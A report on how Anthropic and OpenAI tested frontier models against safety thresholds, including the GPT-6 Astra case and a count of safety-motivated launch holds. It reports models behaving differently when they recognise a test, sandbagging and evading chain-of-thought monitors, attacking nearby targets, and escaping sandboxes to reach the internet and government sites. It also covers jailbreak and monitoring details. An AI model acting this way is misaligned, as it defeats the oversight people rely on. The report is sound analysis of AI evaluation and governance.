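Anthropic contacted the five people who had given Opus 4.6 the higher ratings. It reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or became more pessimistic on reflection, and gave the final result as 0 of 16. Anthropic had a reason to ask, because some of the five had contradicted themselves elsewhere in the survey. But it didn't ask the other eleven whether they had been too pessimistic. The same one-sided checking makes it risky to choose among test results afterwards.

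METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found more problems. One of the five never directly answered the question after the follow-up, so Anthropic should have reported fifteen negative answers and one missing answer. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all sixteen people had put the chance at 40%, Anthropic would still have reported that none of them expected it. Staff could also see from the survey's title that it concerned the next safety level, and one heading referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see" soon.

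Dropping the survey's cutoff probably didn't change the outcome. Even the first answers about Opus 4.6 would have fallen below the cutoff used for Opus 4.5, since five of sixteen is under half and a 100% gain only doubles productivity. (The two surveys asked slightly different questions.) But without a cutoff, outsiders can't tell which answers would have led to a different decision.

METR agreed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but judged Anthropic's evidence inadequate on its own. METR relied largely on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports of such automation. It also pointed out that AI could greatly speed up research without replacing any researcher entirely, for example by running all the experiments while people chose the direction. Anthropic's later threshold, a doubling of the pace of AI progress, covers this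 case better.

In August 2026, Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence than before, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that the company said AI made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the pace had doubled.

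### Scores that are too low or too high

A rule-out test works only if the testers got the model's best performance. In one test, Opus 4.6 had to make a piece of low-level code run faster. Its best result was a 190-fold speed-up with Anthropic's standard scaffold (the software that gives a model tools and guides it through a task) and 427-fold with an experimental one. Anthropic estimates that a human expert would need about eight hours to reach a 200-fold speed-up and about forty to reach 300-fold, so changing the scaffold moved the same model's result from under eight hours of expert work to more than forty. Users may develop better scaffolds after release, and the developer can't test the model with those in advance.

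Testers can also miss simpler ways to improve a model's results. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had not used basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. It thought there was little risk that this had led it to seriously understate the model's abilities.

Tests can also saturate, meaning that models score so high that the tests can't distinguish them. Opus 4.6 solved nearly all of one standard set of hacking challenges, and Anthropic said that it could no longer use its existing cybersecurity benchmarks to track progress. Anthropic also planned to stop running most of its automated tests of research ability. Developers can write harder tests, but this takes time and expert labour, and new models may saturate those tests within months.

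Scores can also be too high because the answers have leaked onto the internet and into the training data. Anthropic filters for this but says the filtering is "not an exact science". In a test for danger, leaked answers make a model look more dangerous than it is. This is safer than underestimating the danger, but it gives developers a legitimate reason to dismiss a high score, and they may use it too freely.

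Models sometimes recognise a test and behave differently, which is the hardest problem to measure. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2* quotes passages reporting that suppressing Opus 4.6's recognition of tests modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour. A model may therefore behave worse in use than in a test. A model could also deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities. Anthropic looked for this by having another Claude model grade a random sample of 1,000 test transcripts and a researcher review the suspicious ones. This method can catch a model that openly refuses or writes about holding back, but it is less likely to catch one that quietly gives a plausible wrong answer.

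Testers also increasingly depend on the model they are testing. Under time pressure, Anthropic used Opus 4.6 to find faults in the software that tested it and to analyse the results. The company did not think this had created a significant risk, because it had found no sign of dangerous goals in the model. But it warned that teams might come to accept code changes they didn't fully understand.

### Acting on an unresolved result

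If tests can't settle whether a model has reached a threshold, a developer can act as though it has. How likely this should be before the developer acts depends on what the response costs. Suppose an unprotected dangerous model would cause $5 billion of harm on average, and that either safeguards or a pause would prevent all of it. Safeguards costing $50 million are worthwhile if the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 1%, while a pause costing $2 billion is worthwhile only if the chance exceeds 40%. Both figures are below 50%, so a survey whose lowest answer is "below 50%" can't help with either decision.

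Opus 4.6 was an easy case by this reasoning. Anthropic had already met the security requirement for the research threshold, and the policy otherwise required only a written argument that the risks from misaligned goals were acceptable. Anthropic had promised to write one for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and it did so for Opus 4.6 while maintaining that the model hadn't reached the threshold. The company therefore did most of what the policy required for a model that crossed the threshold, without having to declare that Opus 4.6 had crossed it.

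Unresolved results are harder to handle at higher thresholds because the required responses are more demanding. Anthropic argued in February that some of the strongest protections might be impossible for one company to achieve alone, and cited a RAND report that called security against the most capable states "currently not possible". If a developer counted every unresolved result at that level as a crossing, it might have to stop for years over a danger that didn't exist. Anthropic also found that precaution persuaded few outsiders, because a company that is unsure whether its own model is dangerous has a weak case for asking rivals or governments to act.

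Anthropic's alternative to fixed thresholds was an overall argument about risk, published every three to six months. Such an argument can weigh a doubtful test score together with what attackers are likely to do and how well the safeguards work, and it can still hold when one test saturates. But the first of these reports, published in February 2026, based its claim about automated research on the same sixteen-person survey. Anthropic said that if it became less confident in that claim, its future reports would need to be more comprehensive.

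Much of what convinced METR also came from months of public use, evidence that no developer has when deciding whether to launch. An overall argument can therefore be too weak on the day of release but sound by the time outsiders review it. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi accepted that Anthropic was right to release the model under its existing protections, but thought that the company's system for deciding this "has broken down". In his view, a company whose model passes every test meant to rule out an ability should either accept that the model has crossed the threshold or build better tests.

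That is the better default when the response is a set of safeguards that still lets the developer launch, since a false alarm then does relatively little harm. A false alarm that leads to a long pause does enough harm that a developer has good reason to weigh all the evidence. It could still commit in advance to which results would defeat its argument, how many attempts it will run, and how much computing power each will get. METR's suggestions for the staff survey would also help: more respondents, neutral wording, and an answer for people who think the chance is below 1%.

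## What happened when models reached thresholds set in advance?

A developer that can't tell whether its model is dangerous can add safeguards and release it, as long as its framework requires nothing more. Anthropic and OpenAI both did this in 2025. In August 2026, OpenAI couldn't rule out that a model had reached a threshold at which its framework required it to halt development, but it released the model 27 days later.

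### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's early policies sorted protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 was the ordinary standard, and ASL-3 was for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons capable of mass harm. Under the *Responsible Scaling Policy* in force in early 2025, the company could deploy a model if it was far enough below the capability thresholds that ASL-2 protections were adequate. It could also deploy a model that had passed a threshold if ASL-3 protections were in place and a follow-up assessment had confirmed that the model didn't need stronger ones.

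Anthropic hadn't found that Claude Opus 4 had reached the threshold for weapons, but couldn't rule it out. The company applied the stricter standard, ASL-3, and released the model on 22 May 2025. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), ASL-3 protections include classifiers that screen for dangerous requests, exemptions for trusted users, rewards for outsiders who find ways around the safeguards, and security controls.

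Anthropic announced the finding and the launch on the same day, so it must have built most of the safeguards before it was sure it would need them. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic counts this kind of "forcing function" as a past success. But because the safeguards were ready, we can't tell whether Anthropic would have held the model back without them. Anthropic had amended its policy on 14 May, eight days before the launch.

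### OpenAI's first High ratings

In June 2025, OpenAI announced that its models were approaching its High threshold in biology, which a model reaches if it gives novices meaningful help in making known biological or chemical threats. It also described the safeguards, tests and security controls it was preparing. The following month it launched ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could operate a web browser and other software, and treated it as High. OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misuse before release, along with stronger security, and OpenAI had both in place at launch.

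OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. According to AI Productivity's *GPT-5.4 System Card*, that model was GPT-5.3 Codex, a coding model, and OpenAI extended the same approach in March to GPT-5.4, its first general-purpose model with safeguards for that level. OpenAI says it strengthened the safeguards with each later launch. For GPT-5.6, it added detectors that read the model's internal activity for signs of misuse, and it used automated attackers to search for universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that get many kinds of forbidden requests past a model's safeguards.

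The ratings rose quickly. When OpenAI published version 2 of its framework in April 2025, it said even its most advanced models could not yet pose severe biological or cyber risks. Ten months later it treated a model as High risk in cybersecurity, and six months after that it could not rule out a Critical rating.

### From doubt to release in 27 days

On the night of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded from several days of internal tests and expert assessments that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, an unreleased model. OpenAI announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

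| Date in 2026 | Days since announcement | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | 0 | Said it could not rule out the Critical level, and paused Astra work that did not meet new security requirements |
| 18 August | 11 | Described a two-week pause of some training, and said its largest planned run was still on hold |
| 28 August | 21 | Restarted the large training run |
| 1 September | 25 | Confirmed the Critical level and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
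| 3 September | 27 | Released the model as GPT-6 Astra |

The framework required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. On 7 August, OpenAI announced a narrower pause, covering only the activities involving Astra that fell short of its new requirements. These requirements included isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, and stronger protection for the model's weights. OpenAI also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and testing. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reported that the company would "slow down" development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required, although the framework's word is "halt".

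OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed on 18 August that the company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI later explained that it had paused this training, including some of Astra's, to make its training systems more secure after the Hugging Face break-in in July, which did not involve Astra. The pause is easy to mistake for the halt that OpenAI's framework had committed it to at the Critical level. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reported the pause alongside the Astra finding and noted that commitment.

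The company told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the break-in, so both events probably shaped them. But the public record doesn't show that the written threshold caused the two-week pause. Only the restriction of Astra work on 7 August clearly followed from the threshold.

### Which work continued

OpenAI never stopped all development of Astra. On 18 August, some of the model's training and testing met the new requirements and was under way, while a significant number of other workloads were still paused. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the secure environments first. Smaller-scale training continued, partly to check the safeguards, as did other research and work on customer products. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) observed that both OpenAI and Anthropic were slowing some of their work, "but neither is stopping".

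Some of this work had to continue because OpenAI needed to run Astra to find out whether it was Critical and whether its safeguards worked. Training is different because it can make a model more capable. OpenAI held back certain larger training runs for future versions of Astra while it set stricter requirements for the environments they would run in. It restarted the largest on 28 August, four days before it confirmed that Astra was Critical. On 1 September it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

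Under the new requirements, OpenAI aimed to alert its staff within 30 minutes when automated monitoring found concerning activity in a training run or test. For the most serious alerts, staff then had to pause the work unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. A run could therefore continue for about an hour after the monitoring first detected the activity. That may be fast enough to stop a long theft of data, but an agent that can break into well-defended systems could do a lot of damage in an hour.

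### How OpenAI tested Astra's hacking ability

Astra solved every task in ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the answers had been in Astra's training data, so it built a second version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. All of them were in V8, the software that runs web page code in Google's Chrome browser. Astra took control of its target much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model, and wrote far less text. During the test, it also found two unreported flaws and used them in an attack.

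Human experts also directed Astra at a well-defended browser and operating system. For the browser, it built a complete attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a web file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to turn an account with no special rights into one with full control.

These results are much closer to the danger than a quiz score. The threshold requires working attacks on "many" well-defended critical systems, though, and the examples that OpenAI published before the launch came from only a few pieces of software. OpenAI therefore had to judge how far the ability would extend to other systems. It judged cautiously, and at some cost to itself, since a Critical rating brings stricter requirements. (A Critical rating also advertises how capable a model is.)

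### What the safeguards achieved

OpenAI had to protect against people who would use Astra to attack others, and against Astra taking harmful actions by itself. It trained the model to refuse more reliably, screened requests with separate classifiers, and applied stricter limits to accounts it considered risky. It also monitored the model's reasoning and actions while customers used it, and could stop a task automatically. Most of the published results compare Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol:

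| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused cyberattack requests written to get past its training | 59% | 91.5% |
| Tried to break into surrounding systems instead of doing a very hard task | 56% of tests | No attempts |
| Resisted malicious instructions hidden in outside material | 96.23% | 99.79% |
| Serious misbehaviour flagged in a simulation of over 54,000 internal coding tasks | – | About half as many flags as Sol |

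The last two results come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). All four results suggest real improvements, but none shows whether the protection was sufficient.

An attacker whose request is refused can try another. Astra's refusal rate was 91.5%, so if attempts succeed independently, someone who makes ten has a 59% chance of getting at least one past the model (1 − 0.915^10 ≈ 0.59). Against Sol, the chance would be over 99%. OpenAI's other safeguards should catch many of the requests that the model fails to refuse. For Astra, the chance would fall to about 4% if they caught 95% of those requests, and to about 35% if they caught only half. Whether the system is adequate therefore depends heavily on the other safeguards, but OpenAI's 1 September statement didn't give their catch rate.

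The second row of the table comes from a test based on the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the evaluation its agents were working on during the break-in, and placed tempting targets nearby to see whether a model would attack those instead. Sol, running without its normal safeguards, tried to attack the targets in more than half of the tests. Astra never did, though even a hundred tests without an attempt would be compatible with a true rate of about 3%. Six days after the release, OpenAI amended the system card to explain how this test related to Astra's training, and added that observing no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

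OpenAI monitors its models partly by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, and this safeguard had also become less dependable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was better than Sol at controlling what it wrote there and less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told Astra to do badly on a test on purpose, it could do so without the monitors detecting it. It could also sometimes evade them while carrying out sabotage the testers had requested.

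OpenAI found these weaknesses by instructing the model to evade monitoring, and its other tests suggested that Astra was less likely than Sol to break rules when not told to. Hidden underperformance can't have affected the cyber rating much, because Astra had already reached the highest level. Such underperformance matters more for thresholds that a model appears not to have reached.

At launch, OpenAI blocked Astra's most dangerous functions for most users. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported that customers could use Astra for defensive tasks such as reviewing code for security flaws, but not for building attacks. A small group of testers got access to the blocked functions first, and vetted defenders were to get it later. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, OpenAI acknowledged that the restrictions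 would also obstruct some legitimate security work. It warned customers that the new monitoring might interrupt tasks unrelated to security.

### Whether a Critical standard existed

OpenAI published something like a Critical standard two days before the release. It said in a 1 September statement that safeguards for a model like Astra must "robustly prevent" malicious users from developing attacks on unknown flaws in well-defended critical systems or carrying out complete attacks on well-defended targets. It said the safeguards must also quickly detect and contain harmful actions by the model itself. The August announcements had already described the security controls for training and testing.

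Together these documents describe what the safeguards should do and many of the measures OpenAI took, but not how well the safeguards have to perform. For example, they report that Astra refused 91.5% of a set of difficult requests, but don't say whether OpenAI would have released it at 80%. OpenAI may have set minimum levels internally, but outsiders couldn't check the results against them before the launch.

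OpenAI had expected to update its framework before any model became Critical, but by 18 August it had not yet done so. It was therefore applying the threshold before finishing the more detailed rules for a model at that level.

OpenAI itself judged the safeguards sufficient, since its framework leaves that decision to the company. Outsiders contributed to the testing, and OpenAI had promised on 7 August to work with government agencies and safety organisations. But OpenAI described their role as testing what the model could do, which is different from approving its release. A White House official said OpenAI had told the administration "voluntarily" about its plans to delay the model. At the time, the government was still working out how to evaluate models before release.

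### Did the rule work?

There is a good case that setting the threshold in advance affected what OpenAI did. OpenAI announced an inconvenient finding within a day, when it could have waited for clearer results. It acted while it was still unsure, 25 days before it was ready to say that Astra had reached the threshold. It also restricted its own researchers, delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and launched with safeguards that outperformed the previous model's in OpenAI's published tests. It is very unlikely that all of this would have happened on the same schedule if nobody had written down a Critical threshold in advance.

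The opposing view is that OpenAI wrote the standard while applying it. When the company published its description of adequate protection, it already knew what Astra could do and how its safeguards were performing, and it declared in the same statement that Astra had met the standard. This again leaves a developer free to choose among tests after seeing the results. OpenAI also had plenty of warning. It promised an update in its framework nearly 16 months before the first doubts about Astra, and the first High rating in cybersecurity came six months before those doubts.

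One defence is that a standard written in 2025 might have been a bad one. The Hugging Face break-in revealed weaknesses in how OpenAI isolated and monitored its agents during testing, and the requirements it wrote afterwards took account of them. But OpenAI could have learned from the break-in and still committed itself to a standard before seeing the safeguard results. On 7 August, for example, it could have published the refusal rate Astra had to reach and the attack an outside team had to fail to carry out. It would then have had more than three weeks to find out whether the model passed.

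The wording of the rule gives OpenAI a lot of room to interpret it. The halt applies to a model that "reaches" the Critical threshold, while a model that OpenAI only forecasts will reach it requires additional safeguards during development but no halt. If the rule took effect only when OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September, the halt ended immediately, because the company specified its safeguards the same day. If failing to rule out the Critical level was enough to trigger the rule, it took effect on 7 August. OpenAI began imposing its new security requirements that day, so it could argue that it had already specified part of the standard, although the public description of safeguards against misuse came 25 days later.

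A clause that allows such different readings doesn't restrain a company much. The threshold clearly changed what OpenAI did in August 2026, but it is much less clear that it ruled out any decision OpenAI wanted to make. A developer with worse intentions could have set an easy standard under the same wording.

### Anthropic's November 2026 finding

Anthropic's next threshold concerned AI that speeds up AI research. Under version 3.4 of its policy, which took effect in July 2026, developers reach this threshold if their models become able to replace all of their research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if they "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of AI progress. The reasons for the doubling must plausibly be related in large part to automated research and seem likely to cause even greater acceleration.

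Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and make their algorithms three times as efficient, so their effective resources grow ninefold. At double the pace, those resources would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year. Anthropic compares the pace with the fastest it has seen without significant help from AI, over at least three generations of models.

Anthropic changed its position within three weeks, while preparing to sell shares to the public. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared successive versions of its prospectus. In the first, dated 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it disclosed that it had determined the threshold was met, based on what it expected from future models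 and its overall rate of progress. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, dated 9 November, Anthropic said it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Both statements can be true, since the system card's statement is about a single model and the prospectus's is about the direction of the company's research.

The evidence had put Anthropic close to the threshold for months. METR saw the unredacted version of Anthropic's August risk report and calculated that its figures implied AI progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.97, which is 1.5% below the threshold of 2. METR thought Anthropic could plausibly have crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it hadn't. No measure of AI progress is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so deciding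 whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold required judgment.

Acting on expectations avoids the delay built into OpenAI's lagging indicator for self-improvement. But an expected acceleration is harder for outsiders to check than one that has already happened. Zinner notes that Anthropic redacted some of its forecasts and didn't say in the prospectus which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected from them.

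### What the threshold required of Anthropic

Reaching the threshold didn't oblige Anthropic to stop anything. The policy lists what the company plans to do:

- Complete ambitious research projects on protecting its systems against the best-resourced attackers.
- Keep logs of all critical AI development work, and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or models.
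- Examine its models' behaviour systematically, partly by studying their internal workings.
- Get better at finding jailbreaks than the outsiders in its established bug bounty programmes.
- Publish its progress in risk reports, with review by at least one independent expert.

The policy also recommends much stronger protections for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them on its own. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, a threshold before the February 2026 rewrite was a "binary trigger" for stopping training unless Anthropic could be certain of safety.

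Anthropic had finished one of the listed measures before it declared the threshold met, at least for chemical and biological weapons. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that on 6 October, almost three months ahead of schedule, the company completed a goal to match or exceed its bug bounty participants at finding jailbreaks. It had compared an automated system with the results of bounties that ran from April to September. The goal covered only the classifiers against these weapons, while the policy's plan refers to the company's deployment safeguards in general.

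Other duties depend on how Anthropic interprets its own finding. The policy requires a full external review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a "highly capable" model, defined as one that crosses the research threshold. The commitment to delay development while Anthropic has a clear lead applies only if the company has such a model or is about to develop one. In November, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold but that its newest released model probably hadn't, so it could argue that the review requirement didn't yet apply. The delay commitment would be harder to dismiss, because the finding was based on future models, but it also requires clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar model.

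Anthropic said in the November prospectus that it was still "evaluating the implications" and would publish more. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page, so Anthropic disclosed a major safety finding mainly to prospective investors. On the eve of the share sale, the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had activated part of its policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, condemned the company for racing towards AI that can build itself. Its chair, Max Tegmark, accused Anthropic's leaders of publicly warning about uncontrollable systems while presenting self-improving AI to investors as a competitive advantage.

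On 30 November, 20 days after the finding appeared in the prospectus, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The policy's plan for the threshold did not require this pause, and the policy made no commitment about how long it would last or what would end it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) described the company's recent steps as voluntary and continued to reject a pause in AI development itself.

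## How often have safety results delayed a launch?

OpenAI and Anthropic have between them publicly held back a model partly for safety reasons at least six times, including Anthropic's release pause of November 2026. The table includes cases in which the developer said it was withholding general access to a model it had already built. It excludes pauses in training and restrictions that a government imposed after a launch.

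| Model | Dates | Length | Stated reason | Did a published criterion trigger it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (OpenAI) | 14 February to 5 November 2019 | Almost nine months | Risk of misuse, such as mass-produced fake news | No, discretion |
| gpt-oss, an open-weight model (OpenAI) | Mid-July to 5 August 2025 | About three weeks | More safety tests before an irreversible release | No, and an earlier delay was for product reasons |
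| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | April to 9 June 2026 | About two months | Too good at finding software flaws | No, and a shortage of computing power may have contributed |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 7 August to 3 September 2026 | 27 days | Critical hacking ability not ruled out | Yes |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (OpenAI) | From 28 September 2026 | Not announced | Risk of unauthorised behaviour | No published one, discretion |
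| Unnamed new models (Anthropic) | Announced 30 November 2026 | Open-ended | Misuse classifiers not good enough | No published one, discretion |

Only Astra's delay clearly followed from a threshold that the developer had published beforehand. That delay may not have lasted 27 days, which is the time from OpenAI's announcement to the release. OpenAI had not announced a launch date. If it had planned to launch on 1 September, for example, the threshold delayed the release by two days.

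### Holds without a written threshold

OpenAI released GPT-2, which wrote unusually fluent text for its time, in stages during 2019 while it and outside researchers looked for signs of misuse. It published a small version in February, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. OpenAI had not said in advance what evidence would make it wait longer. In August, before OpenAI released the full model, two graduates of Brown University published their own model of the same size, trained by a similar method.

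OpenAI delayed its open-weight model twice. The first delay, in June 2025, was for a product reason. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company needed more time because its researchers had done something unexpected and impressive. On 11 July, days before the new launch date, Altman announced another delay for additional safety tests, pointing out that the company couldn't take the weights back once they were public. OpenAI then trained versions of the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, as a malicious user might, and concluded that even these did not reach its High thresholds. The framework supplied the thresholds for these tests, but OpenAI had delayed the launch to run them, and the results allowed it to go ahead.

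Anthropic gave only selected partners access to Mythos Preview because it considered the model too good at finding security flaws for general release, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold at the time, so its published criteria did not require this costly safety decision.

Some observers suspected another motive for restricting access. The Decoder reported doubts about whether Anthropic had enough computing power to offer such a large model widely. If it didn't, the company gave up much less by restricting access than it seemed to. This is speculation, and Anthropic could have had both motives.

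How the Mythos hold ended is also debatable. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which it described as having similar capabilities. The Next Web presented this as Anthropic releasing the withheld model "anyway", while Axios called it a safer version, and an Anthropic executive described the release as deliberately more conservative. If the new safeguards dealt with the danger, the hold worked as intended. But Anthropic hadn't published what level of protection would end the hold, so outsiders had no agreed way to judge whether the safeguards were enough.

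The two most recent cases are harder to classify because both companies referred to a standard without publishing it. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar", the company's head of safety systems said (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance this against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. The company may have set the bar in advance, or it may have become uneasy after seeing the results and only then described the model as falling short of a bar. The framework's requirement that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" risk is consistent with either explanation.

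Anthropic said it paused the release because its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (Amodei's essay, quoted in Johnson (2026), *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The company had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it tested the model further and improved its monitoring. The six-week delay in Johnson's headline refers to a separate decision about training the next model.

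### Pauses in training

A pause in training can delay a launch that is still months away, or one that nobody has announced. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed four such pauses between August and November 2026:

| Developer | When | Length | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Disclosed 18 August | Two weeks | Securing its training systems after the Hugging Face break-in |
| Anthropic | Disclosed around 1 September | Several weeks | Two incidents reported in late July |
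| OpenAI | 20 September to 1 October | 11 days | An agent in training reached the internet |
| Anthropic | November to January 2027, as planned | At least six weeks | Better security and alignment for the next model |

Three of the four cases followed incidents. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in one of the July cases at Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a hacking test run by the UK's AI Security Institute. The company said the model kept believing it was in a simulation after seeing evidence that it was connected to the live internet. Nobody had written a threshold for this behaviour. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed the pauses but told Nolan that decisions to slow down have so far been ad hoc and that the industry needs predictable and verifiable pacing.

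OpenAI's September pause came closer to following a rule. During a search task, an agent that was supposed to see only a stored copy of the web found a gap in the filtering of internet addresses and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet, the company said in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The incident showed that this was false. OpenAI stopped the affected run and later extended the pause to all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

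Because the assumption was written down, its failure was hard to overlook, and staff couldn't reasonably argue that the safety case still held once the model was online. A capability threshold leaves more room for dispute, since a team can argue for weeks about whether a score of 0.604 meets it. But OpenAI hadn't publicly promised to stop all such work if an assumption failed, so the wider pause was voluntary.

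The wider pause lasted less than 11 days. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) counts 11 days from the incident on 20 September to the restart on 1 October. But Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, dates the decision to halt development to 25 September, hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites. If the pause began then, it lasted about six days. It covered evaluation as well as training and was in force when OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September, so the two decisions may be connected. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reported that OpenAI confirmed on 23 October, about three weeks after the restart, that it had resumed the work.

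Anthropic delayed pretraining of its next model by six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Amodei said the company wanted more time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches human intentions and values. No incident prompted the delay. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that smaller research projects continue. Amodei expects these to make up some of the lost time, "but far from all". The launch may therefore slip by less than six weeks, or by more if Anthropic isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

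Amodei argued that six weeks is a substantial delay when leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). A sceptical reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked how anyone could tell the pause from an ordinary gap between training runs, since Anthropic might have just finished one model and be using its computers to refine it. Another reader pointed to sacrifices that are harder to fake, including the transfer of many researchers to safety work. Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical staff out of the teams that build its models. That suggests the company is serious about safety, but it doesn't show when pretraining would otherwise have started.

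Anthropic is also trying out a rule that it must wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on making future models more capable. The wait doesn't depend on a test result, so the company can't avoid it by reinterpreting a score, though it could by deciding that a new model doesn't advance the frontier.

### A rough rate

Whether six holds is many or few depends on how many launches could have been held. We count each time a company has launched a new main model since its first framework. Models launched together count as one launch, and smaller versions such as Haiku and the "mini" models don't count. We include ChatGPT agent because OpenAI assessed it separately under its framework.

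| Developer | Counting from | Launches | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19 September 2023 | Claude 2.1, 3, 3.5 Sonnet and its October 2024 upgrade, 3.7 Sonnet, 4, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Fable 5, Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 | 16 |
| OpenAI | 18 December 2023 | GPT-4o, o1-preview, o1, GPT-4.5, GPT-4.1, o3, ChatGPT agent, gpt-oss, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra | 16 |

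GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic's unnamed models add two launches that the companies put off, if we treat the unnamed models as one. That makes 34. GPT-2 drops out because it came before any framework, which leaves five holds. (The Mythos Preview hold counts against Fable 5, the model that ended it.)

5 ÷ 34 ≈ 15% of launches held at least partly for safety

1 ÷ 34 ≈ 3% held because of a published threshold

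This is a rough count of public cases. The list of launches is probably incomplete for 2026, when both companies released models in quick succession, and any missing launches would lower the share. With ten more launches, the first figure would be 11%.

The result depends even more on which launches we count. Many of the 34 were modest updates that nobody expected to reach a new threshold. If we count only new generations (Claude 3, Claude 4, Fable 5, GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra), the companies held two out of five. That is probably closer to what most people want to know, but five cases are too few to support a rate.

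Four of the five holds have come since April 2026, a period that includes only about ten of the 34 launches. Models had become much better at hacking by then, and the summer's incidents made both companies more cautious. The 15% figure averages a long period with almost no public holds and a short one with several, so it is a poor guide to what either company will do next.

The count covers only these two developers, so it can't show how often Google, Meta, xAI or Chinese companies delay launches for safety. Google withheld its image generator Imagen from the public in 2022, and Meta withheld Voicebox, which imitates voices, in 2023. Both companies cited the risk of misuse, and neither had a frontier safety framework yet. In September 2026, Nolan described Anthropic as the second leading lab to reveal a training pause, after OpenAI, which implies that no other leading lab had announced one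 by then. Johnson reports that models from Google and Meta also escaped their test environments that summer, so those companies had similar reasons to pause.

### Delays that nobody sees

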